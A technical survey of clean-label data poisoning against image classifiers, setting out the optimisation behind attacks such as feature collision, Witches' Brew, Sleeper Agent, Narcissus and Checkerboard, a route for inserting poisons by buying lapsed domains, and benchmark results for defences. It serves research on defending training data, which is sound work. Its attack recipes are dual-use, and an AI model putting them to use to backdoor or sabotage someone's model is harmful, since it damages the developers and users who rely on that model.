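# Defences against clean-label data poisoning of image classifiers: benchmarks, methods and the attacks that survive them

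## What clean-label poisoning is and how its success is measured

Clean-label data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters a few training images so slightly that each still appears to match its label, and a model trained on them makes a mistake the attacker chose. Often the mistake is misclassifying a single photograph that the attacker never altered.

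CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and airplanes. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, altered 500 of them (1%) without changing any labels, and moved no colour value by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on the whole set and then tested it on one photograph they had picked beforehand. In 15 of 20 such trials, the network gave that photograph the wrong label they wanted. It did so in 19 trials with changes of up to 16 steps, and in all 20 with up to 22. The poisoned networks still classified about 95% of ordinary test images correctly, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect an attack. In an illustration from *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), the poisoned network still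 recognises an eagle, an owl and a lovebird, but labels one particular parrot a dog with high confidence.

### Why correct labels do not protect

An attacker who controlled the labels would not need to alter images subtly. Adding the parrot to the training set under the label "dog" would be enough, because a deep network can memorise such an example. But anyone who reviewed the data would see the mismatch. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the term "clean-label", therefore assumed an attacker who could not control the labels. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The attacker wants it to pass one particular bag. A person checks the entire training set, but the altered images look unaltered at a glance and are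 labelled correctly, and the system works normally until the bag arrives.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) had 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies each inspect 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned by one of 16 methods. The annotators caught 91.67% of the images with a swapped label but missed over 86% of those where the attack had changed only the picture. Inspection helped very little against these attacks, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90%. The study covers only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and leaves open whether people do better at higher resolution.

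### How poisons could enter a training set

Shafahi and colleagues suggested putting the images online and waiting for a program that collects training data to pick them up, which depends on luck. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that depends far less on luck. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, and whoever buys such a domain decides which picture the next user receives. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures.

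Someone who buys a domain that hosts training images can change the images but not their captions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines clean-label poisoning by this lack of control over labels. Most researchers who study image classifiers also require that the altered image still fit its label, though at web scale an attacker hardly needs to meet this requirement because nobody inspects the images. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, trained a model that matches images with text, and changed its classification of a chosen image in 60% of cases. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can get poisoned images into a training set and that a tiny share of the data can suffice, but it is weaker evidence about poisoned images that must still fit their labels.

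Carlini and colleagues did not poison any public dataset, and they found no traces of such an attack in the two they searched. They recommended that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the file changes, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they had examined did so. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing, and it does not protect against images that were already poisoned when the maintainer first indexed them. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world. The documented cases it lists involved a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders sent them.

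*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) points out that the labelled datasets for ordinary image classification are often small, which makes them hard to tamper with. Yet most measurements of clean-label attacks come from such datasets, especially CIFAR-10, so the experiments also differ from the threat.

### The terms of an attack

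The *target image* is the test image that the attacker wants misclassified. A *base image* is a clean training image, usually from the class whose label the attacker wants the target to receive. A *poison* is a base image that the attacker has altered. In the luggage example, the target is the picture of the attacker's bag, and the base images are pictures of harmless bags.

The *perturbation bound*, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any colour value of any pixel. Common choices are 8 and 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, or roughly 3% and 6% of the range. The bound is a proxy for whether a poison looks clean, which nobody can measure directly. Without a tight bound, a poison can easily look altered. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reproduced several published attacks called "clean-label" and found that one had made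 a cat unrecognisable.

The *poison budget* is the number of training images the attacker may alter. Papers usually give it as a percentage, but 1% can mean 25 images out of 2,500 or 500 out of 50,000. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the budget at 1% and varied the dataset size, success rates changed a good deal and in no consistent direction. Papers therefore need to report both the percentage and the number of images.

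Such small changes can matter because pictures that look quite different to a person can have almost the same *features* in a neural network. The network turns an image into numbers layer by layer, and the features are the numbers in the second-to-last layer, a summary that the last layer uses to work out the class.

Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are on the training images. The *gradient* describes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and each training step uses it to move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A poison influences the finished model only through the gradients it contributes.

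The success of an attack depends heavily on how the victim, the person or company that trains the model, trains it. In *transfer learning* the victim takes a network already trained elsewhere and either trains only a new final layer or fine-tunes the network on new data. The features then stay fixed or change little, so an attacker who knows them can design poisons around them. Shafahi and colleagues needed only a single poison when only the final layer was trained. In a dog-versus-fish test, the attack worked on all 1,099 target images, while average accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They warn that such a perfect score is unusual, because the final layer had more weights than there were training images and so was certain to memorise the poison. When they trained every layer of a pretrained network, 50 poisons gave success rates of up to 60%. *From-scratch training* starts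 from random weights, so the features form while the network trains on the poisons, and the attacker has to anticipate them.

A *white-box* attacker knows the victim's network, and a *black-box* attacker does not. Many from-scratch experiments fall between the two. In Geiping and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knows the network's design but not its random starting weights or the order of the training images. They also tried a fully black-box attack, uploading a poisoned version of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, to Google's Cloud AutoML service. Even with a large ε of 32, the attacker's label was the model's top prediction in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five in every run.

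### The attacker's problem as a two-level optimisation

Written out, the attacker faces one optimisation problem with another inside it. For a single target image, the formulation of Geiping and colleagues comes to this:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\ell\big(x_t,\,y_{\text{adv}};\,\theta_{\Delta}\big)\quad\text{where }\theta_{\Delta}\text{ is the }\theta\text{ that minimises}\quad \ell(x_1+\Delta_1,\,y_1;\,\theta)+\dots+\ell(x_N+\Delta_N,\,y_N;\,\theta)$$

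$\ell(x,y;\theta)$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with label $y$. Each of the $N$ training images $x_i$ has its true label $y_i$, even if it is poisoned, and $\Delta_i$ is the alteration to image $i$. The right-hand side is ordinary training, in which the victim looks for weights that fit the images, poisons included, to their labels. The left-hand side is the attacker's goal, which is to find alterations that make the trained network assign the target $x_t$ the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. No entry of $\Delta_i$ may be larger than ε, and $\Delta_i$ must be zero for all but $P$ images, where $P$ is the poison budget.

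The problem is hard because $\theta_{\Delta}$ depends on an entire training run, and the attacker would have to trace a pixel's influence through that run to learn how changing it affects the target. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), early work on simple models could solve the inner problem exactly. For deep networks, Huang and colleagues consider the full problem intractable. An exact solution for one training run would also be of limited use, since the victim's run will start from different random weights. The attacker needs poisons that work across many possible runs. Practical attacks use a substitute, such as looking only a couple of training steps ahead, or making the poisons resemble the target in their features or their gradients.

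A defender who receives a poisoned dataset knows neither $x_t$ nor $y_{\text{adv}}$, and so cannot compute the left-hand side.

### One image, a trigger, or everything

The same formula describes other attacks if the goal on the left-hand side is changed. The version above is a *single-image attack*, which papers call "triggerless" or "targeted". The attacker needs no access to the system after training but must choose the target in advance.

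A *trigger attack*, or "backdoor", makes the model misclassify any image that carries a chosen pattern, such as a small patch in one corner. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol. The attacker can decide later which images to use, but must get the pattern into them.

An attack on overall accuracy aims to make the model perform badly across its whole task. NIST calls this an "availability" attack and notes that routine monitoring usually detects it because the standard scores drop. An insider can also carry out such an attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a method for altering every image in a dataset before its release so that models trained on it are useless.

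*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks by aim in the same way, and separately by whether the attacker changes labels, images or both. Clean-label poisoning is a category in the second division, and attackers can use it for any of the three aims.

### Measuring attacks and defences

For a single-image attack, one trial consists of choosing a target and base images, making the poisons, training a network on them and checking the label it gives the target. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the network gives the target the attacker's chosen label. Huang and colleagues specify that other wrong labels do not count, so if the attacker wanted a parrot labelled as a dog and the network labels it a frog, the attack has failed. Each trial needs new poisons and a training run, so studies run few of them. With 20 trials, one result changes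 the rate by five percentage points.

For a trigger attack, the success rate is the share of test images carrying the trigger that receive the attacker's label. Han and colleagues put the trigger on the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the attacker's class, so a rate of 10% means that one model gave 900 of them the attacker's label. In their single-image tests, the same rate means that two of 20 separate attempts succeeded.

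An attack's success rate against a defended network means little without its success rate against an undefended one. In the same experiments, feature collision, an older single-image attack, succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials against undefended networks, so a defence that reduced that rate to zero had not achieved very much.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. A defence has to preserve it, because a model that has learned nothing is immune to poisoning but useless. In tests by Han and colleagues, FLARE, a method that removes suspicious images, cut the success of four trigger attacks from around 90% to about 10% or less, but it also lowered clean accuracy from about 95% to between 46% and 55%.

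The strength of a defence is often adjustable, which makes the trade-off between blocking attacks and preserving accuracy easy to see. Hong and colleagues add random noise to every training image and then remove it with an image-generating model, hoping to remove the poison's perturbation as well. In one transfer-learning test, an attack succeeded 68.8% of the time without the defence. At the defence's weakest setting the attack never succeeded, and accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. At the strongest setting the attack still never succeeded, but accuracy fell to 87.4%, so the additional noise reduced accuracy without improving protection. A real defender could not have known this, because they cannot measure the attack's success rate without knowing its target.

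For defences that filter the training set, Han and colleagues also measure how much data is lost. They compared their own filter, SAGE, with an earlier one, EPIC, against the from-scratch attack of the opening example at ε = 16. The attack succeeded 5% of the time against each filter. SAGE removed 897 images on average, 480 of them poisons. EPIC removed 20,174, or 40% of the training set, and only about 60 were poisons. Removing the same number at random would have caught about 200. EPIC's result shows that an attack can fail while most of its poisons are still in the training set. Clean accuracy barely reflects the difference in data loss, at 89.9% with SAGE and 87.9% with EPIC. The comparison favours SAGE in one respect, because SAGE starts from 20 images that an expert has verified as clean and two confirmed poisons, while EPIC has neither.

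## How the main attacks are built

A defender can find poisons only if they differ from clean images in some way, and that difference depends on how the attacker made them. Some attacks give the poisons unusual features, so that a network places them among images of another class. Others leave the features looking ordinary and alter how training on the poisons changes the network's weights. Several trigger attacks repeat one pattern across many images with the same label.

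Nearly all of these attacks need a *surrogate model*, a network that the attacker trains or downloads to stand in for the victim's. The attacker adjusts the poisons until they have the desired effect on the surrogate and hopes they will have the same effect on the victim's network.

### Placing a poison on the target

Feature collision, the attack that Shafahi and colleagues introduced, makes a poison that looks like the base image to a person and like the target image to the network. With $f(x)$ for the features of an image $x$, $x_t$ for the target and $x_b$ for the base image, the poison is

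$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the poison's features and the target's. The second is the squared pixel-by-pixel difference between the poison and the base image, which keeps the poison looking like its labelled class. β sets the balance between them. The formula has no fixed perturbation bound, but Shafahi and colleagues had the same success in their dog-versus-fish test when they capped the change at 2 steps out of 255.

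Suppose the target is a fish and the base image is a dog. The final layer of the network separates dogs from fish with a flat boundary in feature space. The poison is labelled "dog" but lies on the fish side, next to the target. Training the final layer tilts the boundary until the poison is on the dog side, and the target usually ends up there too. In the dog-versus-fish test, the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average.

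A poison's label conflicts with the labels of its neighbours in feature space. For example, an image labelled "dog" has features close to those of fish images. A defender can look for such cases by computing the features of the whole training set.

Shafahi and colleagues designed the attack for transfer learning. The attacker must know the pretrained network the victim will use, including its weights, but does not need the victim's training data. It is plausible that an attacker would know the network, because many developers start from the same few public ones.

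The attack gets much harder when the victim retrains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues found that the early layers then change until they again group the poison with the dogs and leave the target with the fish, while the decision boundary hardly moves. To prevent this, they laid a faint copy of the target over each of about 50 poisons before altering them further. Huang and colleagues give the overlay's opacity as 30%, which can change a colour value by up to 76 steps, several times the usual bound of 8 or 16. A careful inspector might well notice a change that large.

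### Surrounding the target

If an attacker does not know the victim's network, a poison that matches the target's features in one network may be far from the target in the victim's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, first tried to make each poison match the target's features in several surrogate networks at once. Each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of conditions that a single image must meet, and the optimisation often met them by making the target visible in the poison. When the target was a fish and the base images were hooks, one poison showed the fish's tail and another almost the whole fish.

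Their alternative, Convex Polytope, uses several poisons and requires only that they surround the target. With $m$ surrogates and $k$ poisons, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\{c^{(i)}\},\,\{x_p^{(j)}\}}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}f^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\big\|f^{(i)}(x_t)\big\|^2}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad c_j^{(i)}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}=1,\qquad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

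The inner sum is a weighted average of the poisons' features in surrogate $i$. The weights $c_j^{(i)}$ cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the average lies inside the *convex hull* of the poisons, the region enclosed by a sheet stretched tightly around them. The numerator measures how far the target is from that average. The denominator puts the surrogates on a common scale, so that one with large feature values does not dominate. The last condition is the perturbation bound, which applies to each poison and its base image.

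Surrounding the target is enough because the points that a linear final layer assigns to one class form a convex region. If all the poisons lie in that region, so does every point between them. Zhu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier that gives the poisons their label also gives it to any target inside their convex hull.

The proof has limited relevance in practice because, in an unfamiliar network, the target will almost never lie exactly inside the poisons' convex hull. Zhu and colleagues typically used five poisons, whose hull has at most four dimensions, while feature spaces have hundreds or thousands. The attack therefore depends on the target being close enough to the hull.

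Convex Polytope also targets both forms of transfer learning. The attacker needs no access to the victim's network, but needs training data similar to the victim's to train the surrogates. The poisons can lie farther from the target than in feature collision, and they show almost no visible sign of the target.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in this method. Once the target is just inside the hull, moving it further in does not improve the objective, so it tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between networks can put it outside. Their attack fixes every weight at $1/k$, which pulls the average of the poisons onto the target and so puts the target at the centre of the hull. Feature collision with several poisons also brings their average to the target, but it penalises spread among them, which Bullseye Polytope does not.

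Fixing the weights also saves the attacker a lot of computation. Convex Polytope took about 17 hours on a GPU to make five poisons with 18 surrogates, and 15 of those hours went to finding the weights. Bullseye Polytope was roughly 11 to 12 times as fast. Its attacker knows at most the design of the victim's network, though in most of the experiments the attacker also has the data used to pretrain it.

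The attack can also target an object instead of a single picture. Aghakhani and colleagues made poisons from several photographs of the same object, and the attack then worked on about half of the held-out photographs of it. This matters for the attacker with the suitcase because the scanner is unlikely to produce exactly the picture the attacker planned for.

Poisons of this type still tend to sit among images of the target's true class, so their labels differ from those of their neighbours. Aghakhani and colleagues point out two situations in which this is less likely. If the poisons outnumber the training images of the target's class, they can become one another's neighbours. If the target belongs to none of the classes in the training set, there may be no cluster of differently labelled images around it.

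### Steering the training run

Attacks that rely on fixed features do badly when the victim trains from scratch. Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison stays closer to the original two-level problem by simulating a short stretch of the victim's training. It trains a partly trained surrogate for two more ordinary steps on data that include the poisons, then checks how the surrogate classifies the target. It works back through both steps to calculate how each poison pixel affected the result, and changes the pixels accordingly.

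Huang and colleagues simulate only two training steps, although a full run in their setting has about 100,000. They argue that a longer simulation would fit the poisons too closely to one particular run. Instead, they average over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, and restart each from new random weights when it finishes. The poisons then have to work early and late in training, and from many starting points.

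The simulation trains on clean images as well as poisons, so the published method takes the whole training set as input. The method does not require the victim's exact network, and Huang and colleagues report that the poisons still work with other network designs and training settings. They also used poisons labelled as one class to make the network assign the target to another, so a defender cannot assume that the poisons have the label the attacker wants for the target.

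MetaPoison's objective does not force the poisons to lie near the target in feature space. The attack perturbs each image by up to 8 steps and also recolours it slightly, replacing every shade with a nearby one throughout the image. The total change can therefore be larger than in other attacks with an ε of 8.

Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues called Witches' Brew, avoids the simulation. The attack makes correctly labelled poisons whose combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as that of a mislabelled target, and so moves the weights towards the desired mistake. In the notation of the two-level problem, it minimises

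$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient that the mislabelled target would contribute, and $g_p$ is the sum of the gradients that the $P$ poisons contribute with their true labels. The fraction is their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Dividing by their lengths keeps the comparison from depending on the gradients' size, which varies enormously over a training run. The gradients cover all layers, whereas feature collision uses only the features near the end of the network.

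Geiping and colleagues also prove that every training step on the poisoned data brings the target closer to the wrong label, as long as the two gradients are less than a right angle apart and the steps are small enough. The first condition may not hold, because the attacker aligns the gradients only for the weights of a single trained surrogate, while the victim's network passes through many other sets of weights. In the run they plotted, the alignment still stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it turned negative after an early phase.

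Geiping and colleagues designed their attack for a victim who trains a network from scratch, using a design the attacker knows. The attacker needs one trained network and the images to be poisoned, but not an exact copy of the rest of the training set. This makes the attack fast enough for large datasets. They poisoned ImageNet in under four hours on a graphics processor and estimated that MetaPoison would have needed over 500 days.

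Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons' distances in feature space from the centre of their class and from the target were similar to those of clean images, so a filter that looks for misplaced features misses them. A defender who does not know the target can still compare the gradients of the training images with one another. Han and colleagues describe EPIC as a filter that drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest.

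### Making the network learn a trigger

A trigger attack has to teach the network a rule that applies to new images. BadNets, the 2017 attack that many later ones build on, pasted a small patch onto images from outside the target class and changed their labels to that class. Nothing else in those images fitted the new label, so the network learned to associate the patch with it.

Adding a patch no longer works well when the labels are correct, because the network can classify a bird as a bird without using the patch. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested this on each class of CIFAR-10 by adding the patch to a quarter of the images in that class. The success rate exceeded 50% for only one class.

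Before adding the patch, the attacker makes each image harder to classify, so that a network trained on it relies on the patch. A person can still see what the image shows. One method uses an image-generating network to move the image part of the way towards another class. The other applies an *adversarial perturbation*, a small change calculated to raise the loss of an already trained classifier.

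The patch is a plainly visible black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner of the image. Turner and colleagues also tested a fainter version that only lightens or darkens the existing pixels, and one that repeats the pattern in all four corners so that it survives cropping and flipping. An attacker can put the faint version in the training images and show the full one at test time. However, *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) states that the attack fails once the patches are too transparent to notice.

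Turner and colleagues mostly assume an attacker who knows the victim's network design and training method and has access to data like the victim's. The victim trains from scratch. The poisoned images leave traces because they are unusually hard to classify for a network that has not learned the trigger, and because they share a pattern in a fixed place.

### Keeping the patch out of the training set

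In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) remove the shared pattern from the training data. The attacker chooses a patch and a *source class*, whose images should be misclassified when they carry the patch. The poisons are images from the class that the attacker wants the classifier to predict. The attacker changes each colour value in them by at most 16 steps, so that their features match those of patched source images. This is in effect feature collision with many patched images in place of the single target. The patch first appears when the attacker uses it on the trained classifier.

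Saha and colleagues repeatedly draw new source images and move the patch while making the poisons, so that the attack works on new pictures and with the patch in any position. The conditions in their main experiments favour the attacker. The victim trains only the final layer of a known network to tell two classes apart, and the attacker adds 100 poisons to the 800 clean images of one class.

The poisons contain no patch for a defender to find, but their labels again conflict with those of their neighbours. Before the attack, most patched source images lie on the source class's side of the boundary, and the poisons lie close to them but carry the other class's label. Like ordinary feature collision, the attack depends on fixed features, and Souri and colleagues describe it as ineffective against networks trained from scratch.

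Sleeper Agent keeps the hidden patch but matches gradients instead of features. The attacker computes the average gradient that would train the network to give patched source images the wrong label, then alters the poisons so that their gradient points the same way. Two additions make a large difference. The attacker poisons the images with the largest gradients, since these have the most influence on training. The attacker also retrains the surrogate several times on the poisons made so far, because a surrogate trained only on clean data predicts poorly how the victim's network will respond to training on poisoned data.

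With both additions and an ε of 16, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on a ResNet-18 with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, and 25% of the time with 50 poisons. In these tests the attacker knew the network's design but not its starting weights. Souri and colleagues also ran black-box tests, in which the surrogate differed in design from the victim's network. The attacker still needs training data from the other classes, above all from the source class, to train the surrogate and compute the gradients.

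This attack leaves defenders less evidence than the other trigger attacks do, because the training images contain no patch or common pattern. Defenders have to look for signs in the gradients, as with Witches' Brew. The attacker picks images that already had large gradients, which may help detection a little, but some clean images have large gradients too.

### Triggers that are easier to learn

The label-consistent, hidden-trigger and Sleeper Agent attacks all start from an arbitrary patch and need data from several classes. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who supplies images for only one class, such as a person who sends their own photographs to a face-recognition project. This attacker knows the project's purpose and can collect other faces from the internet, but does not know who else will be in the training set.

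Zeng and colleagues reasoned that a model needs many poisons to learn an arbitrary trigger because the trigger has nothing to do with the class. They therefore compute a trigger that is related to the class. They train a surrogate model on the attacker's class and unrelated public images, then search for a faint pattern that pushes any picture strongly towards that class. The attacker adds this same pattern, which covers the whole image, to every poison and later to the test images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, poisoning 0.05% of the training images was enough to make the model misclassify 86% of the test images that carried the trigger.

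Zeng and colleagues found that the trigger contains a lot of *high-frequency* detail, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a simple detector can pick up. They also found that an attacker can avoid this by searching only for smooth patterns. The repetition of the pattern is harder to avoid. However, they report that a trained network treats the pattern much like a real feature of the class, and that attempts to remove it lower accuracy on clean images before the network forgets it.

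Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, keep the trigger unchanged and choose more carefully which images to put it on. They look for images that are already hard to classify, rather than altering images to make them so, as Turner and colleagues do. The attacker runs the images of one class through a public pretrained network and picks those whose features are farthest from their nearest neighbours in the class. A second version trains a surrogate model on the class and some outside images, then picks the images in the class with the highest loss. Either way, the attacker needs no data from the other classes and no knowledge of the victim's network, which the victim trains from scratch.

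The choice of which images to poison has a large effect on the success rate. With a BadNets-style patch on 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, the attack succeeded 45% of the time when the images were chosen at random and about 92% when they were chosen with a pretrained network. Selecting images also improves other attacks. Narcissus with 25 poisons succeeded 56% of the time on random images, 90% on hard ones and only 13% on easy ones. But selection does not make every trigger effective. On a set of traffic signs, the patch's success rate never exceeded 21%, however Nguyen and colleagues selected the images.

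The three triggers tested are all familiar: a patch, a picture of Hello Kitty blended in at 20% strength, and SIG, a wave pattern across the whole image. None is especially subtle. The blended picture can change a colour value by up to 51 steps, and the wave by up to 20. The poisoned images have correct labels, but some would look odd on close inspection. In feature space, the poisoned images are outliers within their class, but so are the rare, legitimate images that a developer would want to keep.

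Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, dispense with the surrogate as well. They ask which faint pattern would stand out most from the natural variation among photographs. If the same pattern δ is added to every image, their measure of how far it stands out is proportional to

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where Σ describes how the pixel values of natural images vary together. The score is high when the pattern changes images in a way that they seldom differ from one another.

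An attacker without data cannot calculate Σ. Yang and colleagues replace it with the general assumption that a pixel in a photograph usually has about the same brightness as the pixels above, below and beside it. The score then grows with the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and they prove that the best pattern within the bound is a checkerboard that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker.

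The proof concerns this score and does not show that the checkerboard is the easiest pattern for a network to learn. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments instead. On CIFAR-10, with an ε of 10, poisoning 20 of the 50,000 training images gave a 96% success rate. Unpoisoned networks gave the attacker's label to at most 5% of images with the same pattern, so the effect comes from the poisoning. The attack needed far more poisons on larger images. For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues altered 520 images, or 40% of the chosen class, with an ε of 16.

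The attacker needs only some images of one class and to know that the task involves natural photographs. The attack worked whether the victim trained a network from scratch or fine-tuned a pretrained one, although transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 learned the trigger less readily. The attack leaves a checkerboard pattern, the most rapid alternation a pixel grid can hold, which is identical in every poisoned image except where colour values reach the end of the scale.

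### The attacks compared

The first five attacks in the table target a single image, and the other six use a trigger. "Small" means a faint change that can affect every pixel.

| Attack | Training setting | What the attacker must know | Change to the training images | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Transfer learning | The victim's pretrained network and its weights | Small; plus a faint overlay of the target if all layers train | Features close to the target's, with a conflicting label |
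| Convex Polytope | Transfer learning | Training data similar to the victim's | Small | Features spread around the target |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer learning | Usually the pretraining data; sometimes the network's design | Small | Features whose average lies on the target |
| MetaPoison | From scratch; also fine-tuning | The training set | Small, plus a slight recolouring | Altered colours; no fixed position in feature space |
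| Gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | From scratch | The network's design | Small | Gradients aligned with the mislabelled target's; ordinary features |
| Label-consistent backdoor | From scratch | Usually the network's design and training method; data from several classes | Small, plus a corner patch, visible or faint | Hard-to-classify images with a shared patch |
| Hidden trigger | Transfer learning | The victim's pretrained network; images of the source class | Small; visible patch only at test time | Features close to those of patched source images |
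| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | Training data, including the source class | Small; visible patch only at test time | Gradients aligned with those of mislabelled patched images |
| Narcissus | From scratch | Images of one class; related public images | Small | One repeated pattern, often high-frequency |
| Wicked Oddities | From scratch | Images of one class; a public network or outside images | Visible patch, blended picture or wave, depending on the trigger | A repeated trigger on outliers of one class |
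| Checkerboard | From scratch; also fine-tuning | Images of one class | Small | A repeated pixel-by-pixel alternation |

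## The unified poisoning benchmark and why success rates fell

The papers that introduced these attacks tested them on different networks, with different amounts of data and different perturbation bounds, so the reported success rates give little indication of which attack is the most dangerous. In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues reran four of the attacks: feature collision, Convex Polytope, the label-consistent backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor. They started with settings close to the original ones, changed them one at a time, and then designed a standard test. Their aim was to find out how far fear of data poisoning was justified, after a survey of 28 organisations found that they feared it more than any other attack on machine learning.

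### Reproducing the published results

The original experiments were small. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, each feature-collision experiment had 30 trials and each Convex Polytope experiment had 50, always on the same pretrained networks. The hidden-trigger paper had only ten trials on CIFAR-10. For the retests, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per attack, randomly choosing the target, the base images and one of ten trained copies of the network for each trial.

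The attacks still did well. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, Convex Polytope in 88%, the label-consistent backdoor in 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 59%. (Some of the paper's later comparisons imply 69% for the hidden-trigger backdoor, but the standard error printed beside the baseline fits 59%.)

However, few developers would train a network the way these victims did. The feature-collision victim used a variant of AlexNet, an older network, which classified only 74% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training reached 95%. In all three transfer-learning baselines, the victim pretrained and fine-tuned the network on images from the same dataset. In real transfer learning, the fine-tuning data usually come from a different dataset.

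### Changing one condition at a time

The table gives the percentage of successful trials after each change to the baseline. A dash means that there was no such test.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92 | 88 | 86 | 59 |
| Normalisation and augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Normalisation and augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
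| Victim uses a ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 (as in baseline) | 80 | 18 |
| ε of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 56 |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on separate data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim's network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 (as in baseline) | 2 |
| Original paper's pair of classes | 80 | 83 | – | – |
| Target flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | – | – |

*Normalisation* puts the colour values on a common scale, and *augmentation* randomly crops and flips the training images. Together, these routine steps weakened every attack. The label-consistent backdoor almost stopped working, but the version tested had a patch in only one corner, not the four-corner patch that survives cropping.

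The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that networks trained with SGD, the more common choice for image classifiers, are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam. Their results for Convex Polytope support this, since its success rate fell from 37% to 12% when they switched from Adam to SGD. Feature collision's success rate rose from 42% to 51%, a small increase that could be chance. Most of its earlier drop from 92% came from normalisation and augmentation.

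The choice of network made an even larger difference to feature collision, which succeeded in only 4% of trials against a ResNet-18. Limiting perturbations to 8 steps, which leaves very little of the target image that the attack overlays on its poisons, reduced its success rate to 7%. The same limit lowered Convex Polytope's success rate by only eight percentage points, even though its baseline had allowed changes of up to 25.5 steps.

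Realistic transfer learning sometimes helped the attacker. The victim took a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The baseline used a different network, so the ResNet-18 row is a better comparison. Relative to that row, success rates rose from 4% to 16% for feature collision, from 18% to 25% for the hidden-trigger backdoor, and from 88% to 100% for Convex Polytope. The label-consistent backdoor's success rate fell to 2%, but that attack was designed for training from scratch.

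The choice of classes mattered less than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest. They write that success rates change dramatically when the classes are random, but in their own tests feature collision's success rate was 12 percentage points lower on the original pair of classes than on random pairs, and Convex Polytope's was 5 points lower. The original classes were evidently not unusually easy to attack.

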